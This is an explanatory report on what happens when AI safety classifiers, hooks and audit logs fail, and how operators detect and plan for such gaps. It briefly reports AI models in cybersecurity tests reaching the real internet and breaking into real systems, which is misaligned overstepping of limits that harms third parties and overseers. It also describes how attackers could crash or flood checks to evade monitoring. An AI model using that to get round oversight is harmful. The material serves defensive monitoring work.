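How much a lost record matters depends on why the operator keeps it. Engineers can usually debug with a sample of the logs. If a law or contract requires records, a gap can be a breach even if nothing went wrong during it. Software or staff may also search the records afterwards for misuse that the live checks missed, which AI developers call offline monitoring. They can't find misuse in traffic that nobody recorded. One log often serves all three purposes, so a rule that is fine for debugging may be too lax for the other two.

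### What older systems do

AU-5, a control in NIST's catalog of security controls for US government systems (SP 800-53), covers audit logging failures. It requires an organization to alert specified people within a specified time and then take whatever further actions it has chosen, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*. The guidance reproduced by Open Security Architecture allows the organization to take no further action.

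Five optional enhancements add a warning before storage runs out, real-time alerts, limits on network traffic, shutdown, and a backup way of logging. myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* lists three versions of the shutdown: full, partial, or a degraded mode with limited functions. None of these is necessary if the organization has another way to log. NIST also accepts that an organization may consider a logging failure too minor to justify a complete shutdown. Under this control, organizations must therefore choose for themselves whether to fail open or fail closed.

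Four widely used products offer these choices:

| Product | Keeps running and loses records | Stops part of its work | Stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Shutdown setting off | – | Shutdown setting on |
| Linux auditd | `ignore`, `syslog`, `suspend`; `rotate` deletes the oldest records | `single` (console access only) | `halt` |
| SQL Server | `CONTINUE` | `FAIL_OPERATION` | `SHUTDOWN` |
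| HashiCorp Vault | Only if auditing was never enabled | – | Nearly all requests |

Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for a Windows setting that halts the machine when it can't log a security event, explains that two security certifications require a system to prevent any event it should log but can't. Microsoft met this requirement with the halt. According to its Windows 2000 documentation, the halt usually happens because the log or an internal queue is full. Afterward, only administrators can log on, so ordinary users are locked out until an administrator intervenes.

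Automatically archiving old logs has not always prevented this. Microsoft acknowledged that some Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 machines crashed when the log reached its maximum size, even though automatic archiving was on.

The Linux audit daemon, auditd, lets administrators set separate actions for low disk space, very low disk space, a full disk and a disk error. With `suspend`, auditd stops writing to the log and the computer keeps running. With `rotate`, it deletes the oldest records to make room, so an intruder who generates enough events can erase the evidence of the break-in. For systems that must deny access when they can't keep an audit trail, man.cx's copy of the *auditd.conf* manual recommends a separate disk partition for the log and an email when space runs low. It also recommends console-only access when space runs very low, and either console-only access or a halt when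 the disk is full.

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes configuration guidelines, gives different advice for Linux and Windows. Its guideline for high-security Linux machines, reproduced in Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full*, is to disable the system when its logs fill up, which puts detecting intruders ahead of availability. But its basic guideline for Windows, also reproduced by Tenable, is to leave the shutdown setting disabled. Datadog's *Configure auditd admin_space_left Action on Low Disk Space* warns that availability matters more than logging every action on some Linux systems.

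**SQL Server.** Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* describes a useful middle option, `FAIL_OPERATION`, which rejects only the actions that would need an audit record. If a hospital audited access to patient records but not to the cafeteria menu, a full disk would block access only to the patient records. The default is `CONTINUE`, which keeps the database running and discards the audit records.

A US Defense Department rule, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), requires SQL Server's `SHUTDOWN` setting unless the system's documentation gives availability priority over a complete audit trail. Even with this setting, SQL Server may complete an action and then fail to record it, because by default it can hold audit records for a second before writing them.

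HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and cryptographic keys for other programs, fails closed when its audit log fails. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack". A thief who broke the log first could then read the stored passwords without being recorded.

The drawback is that a full log disk can cut off every program that needs a password from Vault. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that administrators can't fix this by adding a second log, because Vault won't process the request to add one. They have to free or add disk space. HashiCorp's support article *Blocked Audit Logging* confirms that the behavior has no workaround.

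One oversized record can have the same effect as a full disk. If a Vault user lists a very large number of certificates, the record may exceed the system log's size limit. Vault now has an option to log only the number of items in such lists.

HashiCorp recommends setting up several logs from the start. Vault needs to write to only one of them, so a second log helps when the first returns an error. But if any log hangs without returning an error, every request waits, even if the other logs are working. A backup log on a remote server can therefore make Vault less reliable.

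Operators should test this behavior too. In *Audit device throwing errors*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, one user reports that Vault kept answering requests despite audit errors. The report is unconfirmed, but it contradicts the documentation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices, but probably not a shop's refund assistant. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

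Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the AI systems.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but in July the European Union postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030.

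Article 12 doesn't specify what a system should do when its log fails. A provider could argue that a system with a broken disk is still "technically able" to keep records, but that argument gets weaker the longer the system runs without keeping any. For biometric identification, where the law lists what each record must contain, stopping is the more cautious choice.

A log can also work properly and still record too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, which a list of tool calls doesn't record.

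### How gaps in monitoring have affected AI developers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers received nothing.

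Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in those 11 months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That review was possible because the raw transcripts didn't depend on the setting that had disabled the filter and its log. The review also depended on how long Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted them after six months, the minimum in the AI Act, it couldn't have reviewed roughly the first five months of the gap. Even a complete review came too late to stop anyone. If a contractor had obtained dangerous help in May 2025, Anthropic would have found out almost a year later.

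In another incident, Anthropic had no monitoring record, so it could not confirm one of its own conclusions about a permission bypass, according to rud.is (2026), a commentary on the same report. At the time of the report, Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

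OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in a similar way. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of their traffic is unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. But anyone trying to avoid monitoring would have a reason to use those setups.

Keeping records is also not enough if nobody reads them. During some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave models that were supposed to be in a simulation access to the real internet, and some broke into real systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic can't rely on its monitoring to reveal misbehavior when it noticed these incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

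That review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic which models and dates the runs covered and whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that Anthropic discovered a fourth in August that had happened in January. An operator with gaps in its log can't rule out other incidents, however carefully it searches.

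### Writing the record before acting

For an action such as a refund, the software can save a record of what it is about to do and go ahead only if the save succeeds:

```
log.write("about to refund", order, amount, card)   # an error here stops the refund
result = payment_system.refund(order, amount, card)
log.write("refund result", order, result)
```

If the program crashes between the two writes, the log contains a refund entry with no result, so staff know to check it with the payment system. If the second write fails, the money has already gone, so the software must retry the write, not the refund.

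A record should also count as saved only once it is on disk. By default, auditd writes to disk in batches, so a power cut can erase records that auditd has already accepted. For high-security systems, its manual recommends a slower setting that forces each record to disk.

If an assistant must write to the audit log before it acts, a log outage blocks refunds, as an outage of any other fail-closed dependency would. Blocking is easy to justify for refunds, which can wait in a queue, but harder to justify for chat.

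### How long a buffer lasts

For chat, the software can save records on its own server while the central log is down and send them later. The time before the buffer is full is its size divided by the rate at which new records arrive:

time = buffer size / (requests per second × record size)

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second, and each record takes 20 kilobytes (KB). The service then produces about 2.3 megabytes (MB) of records a second, or 200 gigabytes (GB) a day. Agents' records are often larger because they include documents and tool results, so the last column assumes 200 KB per record.

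| Buffer | 20 KB records | 20 KB records at three times the traffic | 200 KB records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 records in memory | 17 seconds | 6 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 2 GB of memory | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 500 GB of disk | 60 hours | 20 hours | 6 hours |

The first row uses auditd's default limit for one of its internal queues. A buffer that small covers a brief network fault but not an outage. A disk buffer is cheap and gives engineers time to make repairs, but 60 hours is still too short for a three-day weekend, and covering one would take 600 GB.

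Sending the saved records also takes time. After a 10-hour outage, catching up takes 10 hours if the central log can accept records at twice the normal rate, and 40 hours if it can accept only 25% more than normal.

The buffer needs a limit, because a full disk may crash the assistant. As the buffer fills, the software can switch to shorter records that contain only the time, account, verdicts and tool calls. At 500 bytes per record, the remaining space would last 40 times as long, but the records would lack the conversation text needed for offline monitoring.

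Somebody could also fill the buffer on purpose. One account sending 30 messages a minute, each a million characters long (about 1 MB), would need more than 11 days to fill 500 GB, but forty such accounts would need about seven hours. Limiting how much text each account can send therefore protects the log as well as the safety checks. A local buffer is also easier to tamper with than a remote log, because an intruder who takes over the server can delete records before the software sends them.

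### Stopping some actions and marking the gap

When the audit log's buffer is full, an assistant can do what SQL Server's FAIL_OPERATION setting does and block only the actions that need a record, such as refunds and account changes.

If the service loses records, the log should show it. When an administrator restarts a Windows machine that halted because of an audit failure, Windows records an event warning that some activity "might not have been recorded", according to Microsoft's *4621(S): Administrator recovered system from CrashOnAuditFail*. An AI operator could record when a gap in its log began and ended, what caused it and how many requests it affected. Without this, an investigator might mistake missing records for a lack of activity.

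Numbering the records in sequence also reveals smaller gaps. *Audit request and response failures*, dc-tec's guide to running the Vault-derived program OpenBao, advises keeping an incident open after even one failed write until engineers have found the cause and confirmed that logging works. Staff can sometimes fill a gap from other sources. For example, the payment system has its own list of refunds, but probably nobody else has a copy of the chats.

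### Should ordinary chat ever stop?

Suppose the service with 10 million requests a day loses its log for an hour and has no buffer. If it stopped, it would refuse about 417,000 requests. If it continued, about 42 harmful requests would arrive without being recorded. A classifier that misses 15% of violations would still block about 36 of them. The other six would probably have got through with a working log too, but the operator would lose the chance to find them later. It would also lose the record of the 36 blocked attempts, which might have revealed an account that keeps trying.

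On those numbers, refusing 417,000 people is a serious drawback. Stopping might also backfire, because an operator whose log failures keep taking down its chat service has a reason to log less. An attacker could also take the service down by filling the log.

The case for stopping is that the harm may be unevenly spread. HashiCorp's concern about attacks applies to chat if someone can disable the log and then choose what to send. Some misuse is also visible only across many conversations, such as when someone requests a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. Live checks that read single messages may miss this, so the log may be the only way to catch it.

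For most chat services, it is better to keep running when the audit log stops, save records to a disk buffer and mark the gap in the log. Stopping makes sense where the log is a main safeguard, as in biometric identification or for an internal agent with access to sensitive systems. It also makes sense when a safety check has failed open and the log is down too. A working log lets the operator screen the missed traffic later, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, but without a record that traffic is never checked. A service should therefore let its safety checks fail open only while it can still save a record, at least in a local buffer.

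## How can an operator find out that a check has stopped working?

An operator can screen missed traffic later only if it knows the check missed some. When a check fails open, users get their answers as usual, and the only person who notices may be a user whose forbidden request succeeded.

### "Not flagged" looks like "not checked"

When Azure's content filter is down, unfiltered replies arrive with the usual success code and an error object. In Microsoft's examples, a reply that passed the filter contains no moderation details. An application that looks only for violations finds none in either kind of reply, and the outage doesn't show up in a chart of failed requests. If a proxy strips unfamiliar fields from responses, the error object disappears too, and unfiltered replies look the same as ones that passed.

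By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library records a check that could not run as "not tripped". An operator who charts violations therefore sees the count fall during an outage, just as it would if users broke fewer rules.

A check can also fail to start. In *Claude Code Hook Exit 127*, Mercer describes a bug report from a user whose project folder had a space in its name. The shell split the path at the space, couldn't find the program and returned exit code 127 ("command not found"). Eleven hooks that should have run before tool calls failed this way a total of 6,865 times in one session, and the tool calls went ahead. Each hook could fail only once per call, so this affected at least about 620 calls. When this happens, Claude Code's `/hooks` command may still list the hook, and the script works when somebody runs it by hand. The count comes from one user, but the behavior matches Anthropic's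 documentation.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with its training data. thezvi quotes its August 2026 risk report on filters that had failed to remove certain transcripts "for several model generations without anyone noticing". Until Anthropic found the fault while investigating worrying behavior in a recent model, the filters had appeared to have nothing to remove.

### Traffic that no failure setting covers

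API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, a reference page for the company's AI gateway, lists several kinds of traffic that the gateway never checks, so a fail-closed setting has no effect on them.

The gateway never screens files that users upload or download through its file routes, regardless of the operator's settings. The usage record for a file has empty guardrail fields and nothing to show that no check ran. Developers commonly put the prompts for a batch job in an uploaded file. The gateway checks the request that starts the job, but the prompts in the file may reach the model unchecked.

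Coverage can also depend on the name a caller uses for a model. Suppose an operator attaches a keyword check to one model and later adds that model to a group that shares traffic. The gateway checks requests addressed to the model but not those addressed to the group, even when they reach the same model. If the operator deletes a check's last attachment, the check stops running everywhere, and the gateway logs one warning.

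Azure's filter has documented gaps as well. It does not cover prompts and replies that audio models such as Whisper process.

Outsiders have even more trouble working out what a safeguard covers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. About 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it had found comparable results on the web interface.

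If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards don't explain much of the error rate. But "may have been" is a weak statement from the company that runs the safeguards, and the issue was not new. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic said in 2024 that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer interface later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. That could be true on Claude.ai but not in a voting app that another company built on the developer interface, and the app's maker would have to test the app to find out.

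### What public notices leave out

On October 27, 2026, Cloudflare reported "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in a product that screens traffic to customers' AI applications. In the first two entries of *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), three minutes apart, Cloudflare said that engineers were investigating and then that they were working on a fix. The two entries don't give the cause or the number of affected customers. They also don't say whether the detector returned wrong verdicts or none, or whether the affected requests went through.

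A customer can't estimate from that how many of its own requests were affected. For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, a half-hour failure would affect about 10,000 requests if 5% failed and about 104,000 if 50% failed.

The longer notices about OpenAI's moderation errors in April 2026 and Google's filter outage in February also omit the number of unscreened messages, though they give durations. OpenAI could count the moderation calls that failed, but only its customers know whether their software then let the messages through.

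Anthropic published a count of the exchanges on its contractor platforms while the classifiers there were off, which The Next Web reports as about 133 million over 11 months. Anthropic's earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, did not cover those platforms, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August disclosure. As a result, nobody was counting the platforms' unscreened traffic at the time.

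### Recording "no verdict"

The first remedy is to give a missing verdict its own value in the log, and to make that the starting value:

```
record.verdict = "none"            # set when the request arrives
result = run_check(message)
if result in ("allowed", "blocked"):
    record.verdict = result
```

If each request's record starts as "none" and the check replaces that with its result, the record will still contain "none" when the check crashes, times out or never runs. If the record instead starts as "allowed" and changes only on a violation, a failed check looks the same as a pass. The code that creates the record has to sit outside the check, at a point that every request passes through, or a route without a check will have no records either.

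The unscreened share is then the number of requests that went ahead with "none" divided by all requests that went ahead. Requests that the service refused for lack of a verdict belong in a separate count, which measures lost availability.

API7's gateway records some of the information an operator needs to notice a failed check. When a check fails open, the gateway stores a reason, such as `lakera_timeout`, in the request's usage record and adds one to a counter. When a check fails closed, a label on the gateway's metrics distinguishes the outage from a real violation, so an operator doesn't mistake a broken classifier for an increase in attacks.

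An empty reason field doesn't prove that the gateway screened everything. The field is also empty for file transfers, and for streamed replies that exceed the gateway's buffer when the operator has chosen to release such replies unchecked. The field can also contain a reason when nothing reached the user, because a second check may have blocked a message that the first failed to read.

### A threshold for an alert

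Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, or about 34,700 every five minutes, and its check normally returns no verdict on 0.1% of them. That is about 35 missing verdicts every five minutes. If the failures are independent, the count will vary by about 6 (the square root of 35). An alert set at 70 missing verdicts in five minutes would then go off by chance about once a century.

In a complete outage, the service would reach 70 missing verdicts in less than a second, so the delay would depend on how often the monitoring software checks the count. If a fault raised the failure rate to 1%, the count would reach 70 in about a minute. But a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% could go unnoticed for weeks, while 2,000 more requests a day went unscreened. A second alert on the daily total would catch this rise, because the total would be 12,000 instead of the usual 10,000, and chance variation is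 only about 100.

Real failures come in clusters because long prompts and network faults affect many requests at once. An operator should therefore measure failures over a few ordinary weeks before setting the threshold, which will probably have to be higher than the formula suggests.

Counting missing verdicts doesn't catch a check that answers "allowed" to everything, so the operator also needs an alert on blocks. If the check normally blocks 0.5% of requests, the example gives three alerts:

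| Count over five minutes | Normal | Alert | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with no verdict | 35 | 70 or more | Outages, timeouts, unreadable answers |
| Requests with no record of a verdict or a failure | 0 | 35 or more | A route or hook that never runs the check |
| Blocks | 174 | 100 or fewer | A check that allows everything |

Smaller services need a different rule. An assistant with 2,000 requests a day would normally have two missing verdicts a day, too few for a five-minute count. It could instead alert after three missing verdicts in a row. At a 0.1% failure rate, the chance of three given requests all failing independently is one in a billion. In a full outage, the third failure would come after about two minutes of ordinary traffic.

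Block counts are slow to reveal a failure when the harm is rare. If a weapons classifier normally blocks ten messages a day, an operator has to wait about 17 hours without a block before the chance of seeing such a gap from a working classifier falls below one in a thousand. That is still much faster than 11 months. Anthropic's re-scan of its contractor traffic flagged about 109 transcripts a month as high risk. If the missing classifiers would have flagged even a tenth of those, a separate count for the contractor platforms would have looked suspicious within the first month.

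### Sending messages that the check should block

When a harm is rare, an operator can discover a broken check faster by sending it test violations than by waiting for real ones. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a filter inputs that it should catch and treating any miss as a breakdown. This is equivalent to an industrial proof test, and an operator can run it every minute.

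An operator who tests a classifier once a minute will find a complete failure almost at once, but a partial failure takes longer to find. If one of the classifier's 20 servers is broken and tests reach the servers at random, each test has a 5% chance of hitting the broken one. The operator needs 59 tests, or about an hour, for a 95% chance of finding it.

Test messages have to take the same routes as users' messages, so each route, including file uploads, streamed replies and the developer interface, needs its own tests. While Anthropic's classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, a test through the public chatbot would have passed every time. With 20 routes and one test a minute on each, the example service would send 28,800 test messages a day, about 0.3% of its traffic. The operator should vary the wording, because software that stores past verdicts might reuse one for a repeated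 test without calling the classifier.

A test should examine the check's recorded verdict rather than the assistant's final reply, because the model may refuse a harmful request and make the reply look safe even when the filter has stopped working. The failure is easier to see when the model answers. Klymok (2025), a Microsoft customer, reported on a support forum that inputs for every filter category had failed to trigger the filters on an agent, which kept answering normally. This is one customer's account, but testing with such inputs before launch would reveal the same fault in any product.

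Mercer recommends pairing each test of a forbidden input with a test of a harmless input that should go through, since a check that blocks everything would pass the first test. For a hook, the forbidden input can be an invented word that the script recognizes, so nobody has to risk running a real destructive command. Testing a classifier's accuracy requires realistic examples instead of an invented word.

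### Breaking the check on purpose

Test messages show whether the check works today. To test what happens when it fails, an operator can replace the classifier in a test system with a small program that, on command, hangs, refuses connections, returns a rate-limit error, sends an empty reply or writes "Disallowed" with a capital letter. For each fault, the operator confirms that the assistant behaved as the policy requires, that the log contains "none" and that an alert reached a person.

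Mercer suggests testing hooks by installing the project in a folder with a space in its name, removing a program that the script needs, and moving the settings to the wrong file. The article also includes a small wrapper script that returns exit code 2, which blocks the tool call, if the real script or a required program is missing. The wrapper helps only if Claude Code can start it, so its path has to be right. Newer versions of Claude Code have an `onFailure` setting for when the wrapper can't start.

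These tests are worth repeating after every update, because an update can change what a setting does. API7's gateway used to let requests through by default when an input check's outside service was unreachable, but since version 0.11.0 it has blocked them. Another update made `fail_open: true` take effect on keyword checks, where it had previously done nothing. If an operator had left that line in the configuration, the gateway now lets through requests that it can't read. Some routes also used to scan, incidentally, the reasoning that models write before their answers, and they no longer do.

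### Re-scanning what went through

Once the check works again, the software can run it over every stored request marked "none". Without that mark, the operator has to search everything from the period when the check wasn't working, as Anthropic did. The operator also needs its own copies of the text. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or replies for content filtering, so an Azure customer can't rely on the filter for copies.

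The choice of classifier affects how many flagged messages people have to review. A one-hour outage at the example service leaves about 417,000 requests to check. A classifier that wrongly flags 9% of harmless messages, as Llama Guard did in the curated test, would produce about 37,500 false alarms, far more than a small team can read. Anthropic's re-scan, which looked only for harmful biological content, flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. At that rate, the hour's traffic would produce about four flags. But a search this narrow will miss other kinds of harm. Anthropic's re-scan also covered only what people had typed, not the model's replies, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

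Re-scanning can't undo answers that were already sent, but the operator can still suspend an account, reverse a refund or warn someone whose data has leaked. It can also help show whether the failure was an accident. If one request in 10,000 is normally harmful, the hour should contain about 42 harmful requests. If the re-scan finds 200, somebody probably knew that the check was down, and may have caused it.

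## What do laws, standards and developers' own commitments require?

Most laws and standards relevant to AI safety checks call for a failure plan but let the operator decide what it contains. Few of them are binding on the operator of an ordinary assistant.

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it asks for when something fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans |
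| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | A system that "can fail safely" |
| NIST SP 800-53, SC-24 and SI-17 | Some US government systems and their cloud suppliers | A known state and a set procedure, both chosen by the organization |
| CWE-636 | Nobody; it is a catalog entry | No fallback to a less secure state than necessary |
| OWASP Top Ten 2025, category A10 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Failing closed |
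| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign it | A safety margin that allows for safeguards being switched off |

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's article on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers must take technical and organizational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans.

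*Recital 75*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of explanatory text from the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur. This suggests that the system should stop, but a recital only helps interpret the law, and redundancy usually keeps a system running. If a hiring system lost its check for discriminatory rankings, its provider could switch to a second check, or stop ranking and pass the applications to staff. Continuing without any check would be hard to call resilient, though the article doesn't explicitly forbid it.

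Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system performs. A file that reliably crashes a safety check seems to be such a weakness. The article requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often a safeguard is unavailable.

None of this applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which National Law Review calls the Act's first substantive amendment, postponed Article 15 and the record-keeping duties. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives a European committee time to publish technical standards, and regulators will presume that a provider who follows them complies. Those standards may define "as resilient as possible" more precisely. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, already has a robustness guideline with a section on redundancy and backup plans.

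*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15, so the shop's refund assistant probably doesn't have to.

### NIST leaves blanks for the organization to fill in

Measure 2.6 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, recommends that organizations show that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". That wording fits a model facing unfamiliar questions better than it fits a crashed filter. But Measure 2.6 also recommends safety metrics that reflect "response times for AI system failures", which could include how long it takes to restore a filter.

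Another item, Govern 6.2, calls for contingency processes for failures in third-party AI systems that the organization considers high-risk, which could include an external moderation service. EPIC, a US privacy group, has published a list of suggested actions that includes stress-testing a system under high load and recreating the conditions of past incidents. NIST is now revising the framework.

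SP 800-53, the security catalog that also contains the control on audit failures, is more specific about planning. Its control SC-24 tells an organization to list certain failures, name the state the system should enter when they happen, and specify what information it must preserve. For the shop's assistant, a completed version might be:

> If the refund check times out, crashes or returns an unreadable answer, hold all refunds, keep answering questions about deliveries, and preserve every pending refund request.

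An operator could also name "let all refunds through" as its known state, because the wording of the control doesn't rule it out. An assessor might object, since NIST explains that failing in a known state helps prevent a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

SI-17 requires a fail-safe procedure for each listed failure. The procedure should include alerting staff and giving them instructions, such as to restart the system, shut down processes or do nothing. SI-13 requires organizations to determine how long chosen components usually last and to keep substitutes ready. Switching to a substitute must not compromise security, so a fallback classifier that misses 40% of harmful requests might not qualify. SI-22, which covers backup sources of information, is less strict and allows a less accurate source if an essential service can keep running in a degraded way.

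These controls become binding when a program or contract requires them. Cloudaware's *SC-24 Fail in Known State (H)* lists SC-24 among the controls for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US program that approves cloud services for government use. A company selling an assistant at that level has to choose the state the system enters when it fails, and document that choice.

NIST is also adapting the catalog to AI, with separate versions planned for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The project was still in development in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed it from "Securing AI Systems" that month to comply with an executive order. Until those versions appear, an agency has to decide for itself how SC-24 applies to a safety classifier.

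### Security lists treat failing open as a flaw

MITRE illustrates CWE-636, its catalog entry on failing open, with a network switch. A switch normally sends each message only to the recipient's connection. If an attacker fills its address table with false addresses, the switch may start sending messages to every connection, including the attacker's.

MITRE suggests limiting how many addresses each connection can add, so that other connections keep working. Capping each user's share of a moderation quota applies the same idea. MITRE also accepts that developers may make failure behavior configurable, but recommends safe defaults. By that standard, the strict mode in OpenAI's Guardrails library is only a partial remedy, because developers have to turn it on.

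The OWASP category on mishandling exceptional conditions covers 24 weaknesses, including fail-open behavior, according to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide to the release candidate. MITRE's records show that the 2004 list had a category for improper error handling that also included CWE-636 (failing open), although Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) calls the current category brand-new.

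Secure Code Warrior reports that OWASP advises systems to "fail closed" by rolling back the whole transaction. For an agent that has canceled a flight but not yet booked the replacement, rolling back is better than simply stopping. But an agent can't roll back an email it has sent, so the check has to finish before the agent takes an action like that.

### The code for the most advanced models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which already applies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety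 & Security Chapter*.

The code gives filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. It sets no rule for a filter that returns no verdict, and no target for how often the filter must be available. But several of its commitments would apply to a serious outage:

- Before releasing a model, a developer must decide whether its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that considers safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". "Deactivated" clearly covers a filter that somebody switched off, and arguably one that crashed.
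- The developer must justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
- If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

A developer that listed a long filter outage as one of those conditions would therefore have to report such an outage. If it hadn't listed outages, it would still have to update the report after one that "materially undermined" its justification, but it could more easily argue that the outage hadn't done so.

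If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must fix the problem before proceeding, if necessary by restricting access to the model or withdrawing it. This resembles failing closed, but managers make the decision for a whole model, which would be too slow for a ten-minute outage.

The code has firmer deadlines for serious incidents. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns of, or reasonably suspects, its model's involvement. The developer can leave its analysis of failed safeguards for later reports. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

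A safeguard failure that harms nobody doesn't trigger those deadlines, but it may count as a near miss, which can be a reason to update the safety report.

Going by Anthropic's review, which found no clearly concerning misuse, the incident deadlines wouldn't apply to the missing weapons classifiers on its contractor platforms. However, the safety report must also describe the versions of a model in use and how their safeguards differ, which seems to cover a version that contractors could use without those classifiers. A developer can only describe a gap it has noticed, so meeting this duty depends on its monitoring.

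The code also makes it risky for outside evaluators to flood a classifier to test whether the service fails open. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators, provided that the evaluators don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission. A service that fails closed would stop answering during the test, so the evaluator could lose that protection. The developer would need to permit the test explicitly or run it itself.

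### What a developer has to tell the public

The code doesn't specifically require a developer to publish what its service does when its weapons classifier returns no verdict, how much traffic may go unscreened, or whether the company will disclose an outage. An outsider could use these facts to judge how well the developer has prepared for an outage of the classifier. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

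Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. If a company announced that its classifier failed open, attackers would know to overload it. Publishing a limit on unscreened traffic would reveal much less, as would publishing a count of past unscreened requests after the repair.

A company can promise more in its own framework, but the promise has to cover failures to be useful. "We screen requests for help with biological weapons" describes only normal operation. A stronger commitment would be: "If the classifier returns no verdict, the model will not answer, and we will disclose any failure that lets more than 1,000 requests through." Outsiders could later check whether the company kept that promise.

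### What a safety case assumes about availability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The code requires a similar justification. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, an important piece of evidence may be the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks in tests.

That share applies only while the classifier is running. If it blocks a share *b* of the harmful requests it reads, and a fail-open service leaves a share *u* of harmful requests unscreened, then:

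share blocked overall = b × (1 − u)

With 99% blocking and 1% unscreened, the result is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The drop looks small, but the share that gets past the classifier has almost doubled, from 1% to 1.99%. Outages matter more as classifiers improve:

| Share the classifier misses in tests | Total missed if 0.1% go unscreened | If 1% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
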